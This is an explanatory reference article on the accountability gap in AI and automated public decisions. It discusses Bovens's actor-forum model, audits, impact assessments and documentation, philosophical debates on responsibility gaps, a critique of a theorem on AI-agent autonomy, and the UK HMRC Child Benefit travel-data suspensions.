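# The accountability gap in AI: what it is, and what audits, impact assessments and documentation each do about it

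## What accountability for an automated decision requires

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens retells how William I of England required property holders in 1085 to render a count of what they possessed. Citizens now expect the authorities to do the explaining instead. Public offices and companies increasingly use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to make or prepare decisions about individual people. Many writers hold that an "accountability gap" has opened around such decisions. They disagree about whether the missing element is someone to blame, information, a body with the power to judge, or any consequence when harm comes to light, but they all describe some breakdown in the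 relation between an actor and those who judge it.

### A flagged claim

Suppose an applicant files a truthful claim at a benefits office. The office uses software bought from an outside company to score every claim for fraud risk. Hers gets a high score, and a caseworker who sees the flag opens a fraud investigation, suspends her payments while it lasts, and writes to ask for bank statements without mentioning the score. Nobody has lied, but she cannot pay her rent. In AI policy, the company is called the developer, the office is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person, the one about whom a system makes or informs a decision. Who owes her an answer, about what, and what should happen if the flag was a mistake?

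The applicant is invented, but her situation is common. The Guardian reported in 2024, in an article listed in the AI Incident Database, that more than 200,000 people in the UK had wrongly faced investigation over housing benefit after a government algorithm performed far below expectations. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what proportion the department had upheld. The department gave neither figure because, it said in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial in which an AI model picks claims for review and staff make all the decisions. Both statements can be true because a review is not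 yet a fraud investigation, though the two may feel similar to a claimant who has to produce the paperwork.

The best-documented counterpart involved data matching, not AI. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. It compared claimants' records with Home Office data on air travel to find people who might have left the country. Between August and October 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend the payments. By late July 2026 it had closed about 23,700 cases and found about 14,400 of those people eligible after all, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to the House of Commons Treasury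 Committee.

### An actor and a forum

Bovens, writing about the European Union, wanted a test of whether an official or agency is accountable. He defined accountability narrowly because in loose usage it means little more than good governance, a widely supported ideal that can't be measured. His definition involves an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes this account, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

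The relation usually has three phases. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, how, and with what result, and gives reasons if something went wrong. The two then debate, and the forum can question whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct. If the benefits applicant reached a tribunal, the office would have to say which data her score was based on. The tribunal might ask whether the caseworker had looked at anything except the flag. It could then rule that the office had no good ground to suspend her and order the office to pay.

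Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some consider reporting, justifying and debating enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only handing over information and has committed itself to nothing. This seems right for the applicant, who would gain little from a frank conversation with an office free to ignore the outcome. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, may still be very effective at securing redress, meaning correction or compensation for the person an authority has wronged. The forum that scrutinises also doesn't have to be the one that enforces. Audit offices typically expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply pressure.

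The Child Benefit affair followed this pattern. The National Audit Office investigated and made recommendations, and Marks promised the committee to implement all of them. HMRC apologised to eligible claimants and backdated their payments. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

An organisation can answer well to one forum and badly to another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, distinguishes the account an agent owes to whoever delegated power to it from the account someone owes for a wrong. His example is the World Bank, which two political scientists found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A benefits office could likewise report its savings to the ministry every quarter and never explain a decision to the applicant.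 Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action, or their representatives, almost always deserve a place in the forum. On that view, the office owes the applicant an account regardless of what it owes the ministry.

Writers on AI often use "accountability" interchangeably with "responsibility", "liability" and "transparency". Someone is responsible for an outcome if it is their doing in a way that merits praise or blame; a manager may have to answer for a subordinate's error without being to blame for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and an office could meet it by settling without explaining anything. Transparency is the availability of information. Bovens treats it as only a prerequisite for accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular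 forum examining it.

### Five conditions

Bovens breaks his definition of accountability into seven elements, which reduce to four without much loss: an actor under an obligation, an account that explains and justifies the actor's conduct, a forum that can question and judge, and a possible consequence. He does not list the standard by which the forum judges as a separate element, although he notes that legal accountability is the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed legal standards. Lechterman includes standards explicitly. He argues that accountability requires agreement on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, as well as an actor who is able to give that account. He defines an accountability gap as a systematic failure of either requirement. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) also includes standards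 among its seven features of the accountability relation, and Johnson, an applied ethicist, counts shared norms among the things that make accountability a social practice.

With the standard added, accountability requires five things: an actor who must answer, an agreed standard, an account, a forum that can test and judge the account, and a consequence that includes redress. This list is this reference's own summary. The closest published version is in *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications. Its five dimensions are actor, forum, standards, process and implications.

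The benefits applicant may first struggle to identify the actor, because the caseworker points to the software, the developer replies that it only supplies a score, and the manager says that the caseworker decided. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out which official did what. This is probably best for the applicant too, because the office answers to her and settles the blame with its developer later. The office still needs someone on its staff with authority over the system. HMRC's internal auditors found that it had no such person for its travel-data exercise. Staff at a workshop dropped an early check of payroll records, which had screened out people with UK jobs during the pilot, and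 no senior official had to approve the change. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, considers the AI itself as the actor and concludes that too often people can neither question nor sanction it. That is a good reason to keep an organisation in the role.

The standard fails when the two sides measure different things. The office may judge its software by the money it saves, while the applicant wants to know whether anyone had good reason to suspect her in particular. Unless someone has settled how much evidence justifies a suspension, both can be right by their own measures. HMRC, for example, had a duty to reduce fraud and a Customer Charter that committed it to simplicity. It sent claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with over 70 questions.

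An office may be willing to explain a decision but unable to do so. If it stored the flag but not the data or the software version that produced it, nobody can later reconstruct why this claim scored high. The problem is not limited to opaque models. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how many people had received the long letter, because it could not easily extract the data.

A forum can lack power over the point that matters. The tribunal that hears the applicant's appeal might have no right to inspect the developer's software, or no one able to understand it. In the HMRC case, a cross-government board reviewed the exercise before the rollout and recommended it, but the board's remit was data sharing, and HMRC had no duty to tell it afterwards that the payroll check had been removed.

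The fifth condition specifies redress because a minister's resignation would satisfy Bovens's definition without helping the applicant. Redress can also be incomplete. The office might clear her and restart her payments but leave the flag on her file, so that her next claim also scores high. It might pay the arrears but not the charges she ran up on late rent.

### Documentation, impact assessments and audits

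Most proposals for closing the accountability gap rely on audits, impact assessments and documentation. Documentation means structured records about data, models or systems, such as datasheets and model cards. Developers usually write these records while building or releasing a system, and deployers sometimes add their own. The records are for buyers, regulators and sometimes the public.

An impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom a system may harm, with a plan to reduce that harm. The developer or deployer normally prepares it before deployment, for its own decision-makers and for any regulator or public body that requires one.

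An audit is an evaluation of a system or organisation against stated expectations, for accountability. An organisation can do its own audit or hire a contractor, and an outsider can do one without a contract. Audits can take place before or after deployment and can serve managers, regulators or the public.

Audits, impact assessments and documentation mainly supply the account. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audit information does not guarantee accountability, since forums must still work to understand and apply it. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about professional standards of care, in which they include documentation. Impact assessments fit the model least easily because they are forecasts, and accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. A forecast becomes useful to a forum once somebody compares it with what happened. HMRC's equality assessment,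 for example, had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants, and the auditors could compare that prediction with the suspended payments.

### Checking a process, an average or one decision

These instruments can also check different things. One is process compliance, which means that the office carried out the steps that a law, a standard or its own policy requires. Another is average performance, which is assessed with an aggregate measure, a statistic over many cases such as the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent. A third is individual reliability, which is how far anyone can trust the output for one particular applicant.

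The faults a process check can catch depend on which steps it covers. HMRC did well on several such checks. It had a legal basis for using the data, ran the pilot the law required, and analysed the effects on equality. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report from mid-November 2025, which described the data exchange as still working "as expected and agreed". That seems to have been correct. Even an unplanned change that extended the period of travel examined from 12 months to five years stayed within the data-sharing agreement. Yet by the end of that month, most of the people whose cases HMRC had closed were turning out to be eligible. The internal audit in December covered different steps, checking who had approved what, and found serious weaknesses.

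In the pilot, HMRC found 61% of the claimants it investigated ineligible, against 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and it took this as support for suspending payments immediately. But in the pilot, experienced staff had run the payroll check. On a like-for-like basis, the National Audit Office put the ineligible share at 54% in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. The overall rate also concealed large differences between groups. Marks reported that 744 of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, about 90%, were eligible. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic and across the land border, so the flight data contained no return.

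HMRC could not tell from any of these percentages whether a given claimant lived in the UK. A payroll record or a telephone call could help, and by mid-November 2025 HMRC had reinstated 5,327 payments after going back to the payroll data. The National Audit Office states that its review "does not look at individual claims". That limit is sensible for an inquiry into how a department ran a programme, but it means that no claimant can use the report to show that HMRC was wrong about her. The benefits office in the example could pass audits of its procedures and error rates and still be investigating the wrong person. Checks of single decisions also go wrong. The number of people HMRC had ruled ineligible fell from about 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July, as the results of formal reconsiderations came in.

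## The gap as missing responsibility

A person wrongly flagged by a system may find that nobody was at fault, or that nobody will admit fault. One group of definitions describes the accountability gap as this lack of anyone who can properly be blamed or who has to answer for what happened. Blame and the duty to answer can fall on different people, as when a manager answers for a subordinate's mistake. Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether it removes the blame, the duty to answer, or neither.

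### Four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), before software that learns from data was in wide use, that computing had created four barriers to accountability. She took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. The four barriers are many hands, which obscure who caused a harm; bugs, talk of which makes faults look like accidents; the computer as scapegoat, blamed in place of a person; and ownership without liability, which lets a company profit from software and disclaim the damage. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Nissenbaum and three colleagues argued that machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, has made these barriers harder to overcome.

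In 1996 the "many hands" were scattered engineering teams, suppliers of other software and makers of hardware. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, collect the data, train and compare models, and monitor the model in use. These people may work for different companies. A small developer often adapts a general-purpose model that a large one trained, and many people contributed to that model too. If a fraud score treats one group of claimants badly, the cause might lie in the original data, the adaptation, or the benefits office's choice of cut-off. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. That seems right where firms keep records, but tracing the cause still leaves open whether the maker of the general model should have warned against this use or the adapter should have checked.

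Programmers have long described bugs as a natural hazard of large systems, but as debugging tools improved, some errors once put down to bad luck came to look negligent. Machine learning makes it easier again to see errors as unavoidable, because some error is part of the method. Developers even distrust a model with perfect accuracy, since it has probably fitted its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. This gives them a respectable reason to call a particular mistake inevitable, but they can also use it to excuse avoidable mistakes, such as assuming that criminals have recognisable faces.

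Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is a cause of the harm but has no intentions. Mathematics can be blamed in the same way. When presented with evidence of bias in its risk-assessment tool for the criminal courts, the company Northpointe replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to one by which the tool showed no bias. The definitions may conflict, but someone still chose which one to satisfy.

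The fourth barrier has changed least. Terms of service still disclaim liability, and AI vendors cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine their systems.

### An error rate as an excuse

Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with a promised accuracy of 94%. If it achieves 94% in use, its developers can say they expected all the misdiagnoses, 60 in every 1,000 patients. If accuracy falls well below 94%, they can call the shortfall a bug, although the real cause may be negligence or a change in the kind of patient. Either excuse leaves nobody answerable to a misdiagnosed patient, and the developers can switch between them. If she doesn't accept that her result was within the margin of error, they can say it was a bug, and if she rejects that too, they can say the model is performing to specification.

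This excuse fails because, even if some error is inevitable, people decided how much to accept. They chose the data and the model, settled on 94% as good enough, and used the system on patients. Developers also have some control over the effects of chance. Training the same tumour-detection model on the same data in a different order can change its performance by a surprising amount, and a developer who knows this can train several versions and compare them.

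A clinic that expects 60 errors per 1,000 patients could arrange second tests in advance and decide who will answer to the patients who get wrong results. A developer that meets the promised error rate keeps its promise to the clinic, but the patients were not party to that promise.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made a stronger claim, which is that for some machines nobody is to blame even if everyone involved is honest, careful and easy to find. His argument has four steps:

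1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough knowledge of its behaviour, and enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual states how the machine will behave, so an operator who starts it accepts responsibility for the results. If it departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
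4. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions for which nobody can justly bear responsibility.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. A lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have designed such errors out, because the lifts learn by making them. Matthias rejects a statistical defence too, writing that it is not "a useful answer to the responsibility question" to say that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. Cooper and colleagues would agree, but because they think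 such figures hide the people responsible, whereas Matthias thinks that in these cases no one is.

The main question is how specifically a person must be able to foresee a harm to be blamed for it. The manufacturer couldn't predict that particular wait, but it could easily predict that lifts that experiment will sometimes strand someone. Such general foresight is often enough for blame. A driver who knows his brakes are failing can be blamed for hitting a pedestrian even if he couldn't know which one he would hit. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the main one for the person left waiting.

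The third step also applies only to some systems. A developer can stop training a fraud score before release, and the benefits office can then test the fixed model before relying on it. The model may still be opaque, but its rules will not change between the test and the decision.

### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of several gaps, and that gaps can arise without machine learning, as they do in bureaucracies and corporations. They distinguish four gaps, which the flagged benefits claim can illustrate.

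| Gap | What is missing | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who did wrong and has no good excuse | The developer, manager and caseworker each contributed a little, and none of them could foresee this suspension |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The caseworker cannot tell the applicant, or a colleague, why the score was high |
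| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | The developer's engineers made the important choices, and the tribunal never hears from them |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody thinks it is their job to ask what happens to people whom the system wrongly flags |

The culpability gap matters partly because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to take care, and their victims are less likely to receive compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the public accountability gap to a shift in who exercises discretion in government. Case managers once made judgements face to face with citizens, but with software, much of that judgement moves to the programmers who translate legislation into code and the analysts who assemble the data, often at private firms that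 answer to no electorate. They cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of the welfare systems they ran for American states.

Active responsibility concerns what people should do before harm occurs, and it can fail in two ways. The manager of an IT company may believe that limiting her product's harm to users is not her job. A soldier with an AI weapon may know what the law requires but lack the training to comply or the strength to resist pressure from his superiors.

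These distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap can leave another open. A doctor who learns to explain an AI system's diagnosis narrows the moral accountability gap, but if the diagnosis is wrong there may still be nobody to blame.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers deny that technology creates any such gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), connect the dispute to older ones in the theory of responsibility. One old question in that theory is whether blame must track some prior fact about a person's control. If it must, a new machine can leave nobody to blame. But if the practice of holding one another responsible partly determines who is responsible, people can adjust the practice when the machine arrives.

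The sceptics' case is strongest where an organisation has chosen to deploy the system. A benefits office that buys a fraud score makes a deliberate decision, usually to save money, and it can ask for the error rate before it signs. It can know that the system will wrongly flag some applicants without knowing which ones. It could keep its old procedure, demand better tests, or have staff investigate each flag before suspending anyone's benefits. It can also agree in advance to take responsibility for the system's mistakes as it would for its own.

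Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who believe the gaps exist, accept much of this. In their view, a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be to blame when it kills civilians, and so can a car company's manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They are less sure about engineers, who have less power over such decisions.

Other writers accept that AI leaves nobody to blame for some harms but don't see this as a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this argument by Simpson and Müller (2016), who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though the builders took every reasonable precaution. They argue that society accepts that nobody is to blame for such a collapse, and could accept the same for harms caused by AI if the risk to each person were as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody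 has yet settled what reasonable care in AI would be, and that if engineers settle it alone, they may excuse one another. For a similar reason, courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), goes further and welcomes some gaps, because leaving a choice to a machine may spare a person a heavy burden when every option wrongs someone. This argument is hard to extend to the benefits office, which could have checked the claim before it stopped the payments.

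The sceptics seem right that learning machines don't make it impossible to find someone responsible, at least where an organisation knew the risks and had alternatives. But an organisation that could accept responsibility may not have done so. HMRC's travel-data exercise matched records without using AI, yet it had an accountability gap because no one at HMRC had authority over it.

### Blame for the nearest person

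Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person shields the system and the company behind it from blame. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar tactic, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a manufacturer accuses the user of misuse although its own interface or claims were misleading. Their example is Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot feature.

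In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode, with a human operator on board, struck and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process that followed for relying on a narrow notion of control, which directed attention to the operator. An inattentive operator may deserve some of the blame, but other people decided how well the car had to detect pedestrians before it went on the road, and how much of the remaining danger one operator could reasonably guard against.

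The caseworker at the benefits office could end up in the same position. Even if the office can truthfully say that staff make all the decisions, the caseworker can fairly answer for a suspension only with the time to look into the claim, access to the evidence behind the score, and the authority to overrule it. Without these, putting a human in charge of the final step makes matters worse, because the office appears to have filled the gap while a junior employee takes the blame.

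### AI agents and the "Accountability Horizon"

AI agents, which plan their own steps, choose tools and act with little supervision, have revived Matthias's argument. An agent can surprise its operator even if it does not learn while in use, because it can act on information that no person has looked at. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that no way of assigning responsibility to individual participants is legitimate above a certain level of autonomy.

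The theorem concerns people and AI agents who influence one another in a loop. A physician might correct a diagnostic model, for instance, and the model might then change its advice. Each participant receives a share of the responsibility for an outcome, and the shares must satisfy four conditions:

- Only participants who affected the outcome have a share.
- No participant's share is larger than the probability with which that participant could foresee the outcome.
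- At least one share is more than negligible.
- The shares add up to 1.

An AI agent's autonomy can be scored from 0 to 1 by multiplying two fractions: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let A be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant can foresee some outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − A. If each participant's share of responsibility is limited by what they can foresee, the shares of n participants total at most n(1 − A), which is less than 1 whenever A is greater than 1 − 1/n. For three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, they can carry at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the responsibility, which leaves at least a tenth unassigned.

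The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the conditions, and the cap on shares is the least plausible of them. Suppose a man spins a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, fires once at a stranger and kills him. He could foresee a one-in-six chance of killing him, so the cap limits his share of the responsibility to one sixth. Nobody else was involved, so the shares cannot add up to 1, and the conditions produce a responsibility gap without any AI.

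The requirement that shares add up to 1 is also doubtful. Courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm, as Tibebu and Shemtaga mention. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a group.

The choice of participants matters just as much, because the model includes individual humans and AI agents but not the organisation that put them together. The paper's hospital example has five physicians and three AI agents, but the hospital itself is not a participant. The loop in question contains one physician and two of the agents, with A at 0.175, so the physician can carry at most 82.5% of the responsibility. The rest must fall on software, yet the paper classes this arrangement as one where legitimate accountability is possible.

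The proof also has a difficulty, because it assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome, while the model allows outsiders to send information into the loop. In the hospital example, the third AI agent is outside the loop and does this.

The evidence for real systems is thin. None of the three worked examples contains a gap. Two of them, the hospital and a financial-trading system, fall below the threshold. In the third, officials review what AI systems produce and there is no feedback loop, so the theorem does not apply at any level of autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga obtain a gap only by raising A in the trading example from 0.621 to 0.7. Their simulations of 3,000 artificial groups, as they say, test the model's internal consistency and not its fit to deployed systems. The theorem gives Matthias's argument a precise form and draws attention to feedback loops. But it does not show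 that a company that deploys agents is unable to answer for them, because it leaves the company out.

### Assigning the duty to answer

If the gap is a lack of responsible people, closing it means deciding, before anything goes wrong, which people or organisations will have the duty to answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci develop this idea as "meaningful human control". For each significant action of a system, at least one person should understand what the system can and cannot do, know that she may have to answer for it, and be able to fulfil that role. They also require that the people and machines together respond to the reasons that matter, such as evidence at the benefits office that the claimant is honest. An overworked caseworker with no power to overrule the score would not meet this standard, but a senior official who could suspend the software might.

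Cooper and colleagues recommend standards of care for each stage of development, and lasting institutions with the power to call people to account. For some harms, they also favour strict liability, a duty to compensate the victim without proof of fault, and would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This suits the skin-cancer system well because the patient would not have to show which of the many people involved made the mistake, and the developer could not avoid liability by citing the 94% figure.

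But liability has limits. A rich company may treat compensation as a running cost, and carelessness that hurts nobody goes unpunished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want professionals to have duties to prevent harm as well as any duty to pay for it.

More information alone would not be enough. Suppose the applicant obtained a complete explanation of her score, with the name of everyone who had worked on the software. She might learn that twenty people had each made a defensible choice, and still not know which of them, if any, owed her an answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that some systems can be understood only after the event and only by a few experts, which is too late to prevent the harm. An explanation is also not always necessary. The commander who knew that his system was unpredictable can be to blame even if nobody finds out why it fired.

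## The gap as missing information, oversight or consequences

An organisation may accept that it has to answer for a system and still face no effective questioning, judgement or penalty. Several definitions of the accountability gap start from this situation but disagree about what is missing. Some writers think the main problem is that warnings of harm come too late. Others point to a lack of agreed terms, technical records, or a body with power over the company.

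### Harm that comes to light too late

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes the gap largely as it looks from inside a technology company, and eight of its nine authors worked at Google. Outsiders usually audit a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people. The developers could act sooner, but they find it hard to foresee the harm. Once the system is in use, problems can be difficult or impossible to trace to their source. Outside auditors can often do little about this because they can only submit inputs and study the outputs, without seeing the training data or intermediate models.

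Raji and colleagues define accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential effects. The organisation that builds or uses an algorithm can be accountable in this sense, but the algorithm itself can't, because it is not a moral or legal agent. Unlike Bovens's definition, theirs does not specify a forum. A company could satisfy much of it by knowing exactly who decided what, and why.

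Raji and colleagues therefore propose an internal audit, carried out by a dedicated team of employees before launch. The team can see the data and the earlier models, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. It judges the system against the company's own ethical principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague and of little use for accountability, but consider them good enough to work with until more universal standards exist. They also want this review kept separate from ordinary quality testing, because a product can work reliably and still cause harm, as when a reliable power station pollutes the area around it.

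At the benefits office, an audit of this kind might have caught the problem before anyone bought the software. The developer's auditors could, for example, have tested the score on truthful claimants with irregular earnings and recorded who chose the cut-off. That would have helped the applicant if they had thought to test cases like hers, but it would not have given her anyone to complain to.

### Terms that nobody has agreed

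People who call for accountability, in AI and elsewhere, often have different things in mind. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Under Lechterman's definition, there is a gap when the parties disagree on the terms of accountability, or when they agree on them but don't deliver.

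The two failures need different remedies. If the benefits office believes it answers only to the ministry, and the applicant believes it answers to her, a statute or a court ruling could settle the disagreement. But if the law already entitles her to an explanation and the office cannot produce one, another statute granting the same right will not help.

Medicine has examples of both. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) reports that developers call a system "agentic" if it plans and reasons in several steps, while the people who install it in clinics use the word for limited automation of routine work. The same product can therefore be agentic to one group and not to the other, which makes it easier for each to say that someone else is responsible. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses "accountability vacuum" for a gap in both how responsibilities for clinical AI are assigned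 and how they work in practice. Agyei adds that the term does not mean that no law applies.

Lechterman traces the gap to the number of people and machines involved, the opacity of their methods, and moral and regulatory disagreement. The disagreement would remain even if every system were fully transparent. A credit-rating algorithm might be designed with good intentions, widen access to loans and reduce defaults, yet still treat some people unfairly. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to intentions, actions and results. Writing more standards does not necessarily help. One study had counted 84 sets of ethical principles for AI by 2019, and Lechterman warns that having so many lets companies choose the standards that burden them least.

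He therefore cautions against expecting too much of accountability. It lets people verify that someone complied with a standard, but they still have to decide what the standard should be. Officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, highly accountable. Suppose the benefits office's rule is to suspend payments whenever the fraud score exceeds 0.75, and the applicant scored 0.78. A perfectly accountable office could prove that it had followed its rule. Legislators, courts and the public would still have to decide whether a score of 0.78 is a good enough reason to stop someone's rent money.

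Accountability can still begin before everyone agrees on standards. Lechterman argues that some wrongs violate standards that hardly anyone disputes, and that accounts of what happened can show where new standards are needed. If the office had to report how many of the people it suspended turned out to be honest, people might start to debate the cut-off.

### A forum with power over the actor

Other writers consider the relationship between the parties more important than the quality of the account. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, summarise an influential version by Wieringa (2020), who applied Bovens's definition to AI. In Wieringa's version, the people who develop and use a system must explain and justify its design, use, decisions and outcomes to various forums. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that the phrase "algorithmic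 accountability" misleads people into treating accountability as a property of the algorithm, which a developer could supply by publishing how it works. They think the term means little unless the people affected have some formal way to demand changes.

Metcalf and colleagues add the public as a third party alongside Bovens's actor and forum. If a regulator deals only with developers, and relies on them to measure their own systems, its idea of compliance tends to move closer to theirs. The public can counteract this if it is able to challenge the regulator as well as the developer, usually in court.

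In the United States, it is difficult to sue over errors in a database or a score. A federal court will hear a claim only if the plaintiff has "standing", which requires an injury that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it. Under Supreme Court rulings from 2013 and 2016, neither fear of future harm nor a bare breach of procedure is enough. Such errors often fail the test until they lead to further harm.

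Even plaintiffs with a definite grievance may lack the documents to support it. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators accused YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company, of restricting their videos because of their race. They cited criticism of Google's filtering tools by Timnit Gebru, who had helped write *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The court said it could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools, and YouTube did not have to document its moderation system. By contrast, European data protection law helped ride-hailing drivers win a case seeking data from Uber and Ola on their earnings, work assignments and suspensions.

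Some regulators also have less power than they appear to have. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reports that in AI hiring, they check documents and audit reports instead of the systems themselves. This makes inaccurate reports hard to catch.

The benefits applicant can appeal to a tribunal, but it has little power over the developer, and its remedy doesn't address the cause of her problem. The tribunal considers only her case, although her score is based on data about thousands of people. It could restore her payments and still leave the software flagging similar claimants.

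### A duty to explain without the records

A forum with all the necessary powers may still question an organisation that can't answer. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that European law is getting better at identifying who has a legal duty, but that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The decision may have relied on a model, several data sources and a set of business rules, each controlled by a different company. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or the threshold that produced the result.

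Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the duty to explain can fall on the people furthest removed from the AI model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a hiring system that a software company builds on another company's general-purpose model. The model's provider gives certain information to the software company, which gives instructions to the human resources department. That department must then explain the main elements of its decision to a rejected applicant.

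Better contracts would solve only part of this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the regulated user of a system may not know about a risk. The supplier may be keeping it confidential, the supplier may not know that it created the risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together. A contract can require a supplier to disclose only the risks it knows about. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that some researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see beyond its contractual partners. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem of the same name concerns autonomy, not supply chains.

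Even if every supplier cooperated, someone would still have to assemble the explanation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds few or no standards for doing this across organisations, and asks whether an output that several AI systems produced together needs an explanation made up of several smaller ones.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process was adequate. In a hypothetical example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 goes through because staff review only scores of 0.75 or more, and it later proves fraudulent. The log shows that the system applied the rule correctly, but an investigator would also need to know whether the model scored the payment properly and whether 0.75 was a sensible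 threshold for payments of that type.

The benefits applicant has the opposite problem, because she was honest but her score of 0.78 was above the threshold. The office could use a log of the score and the rule to defend itself against a charge of breaking its own procedure, but she could not learn from that log why she scored 0.78.

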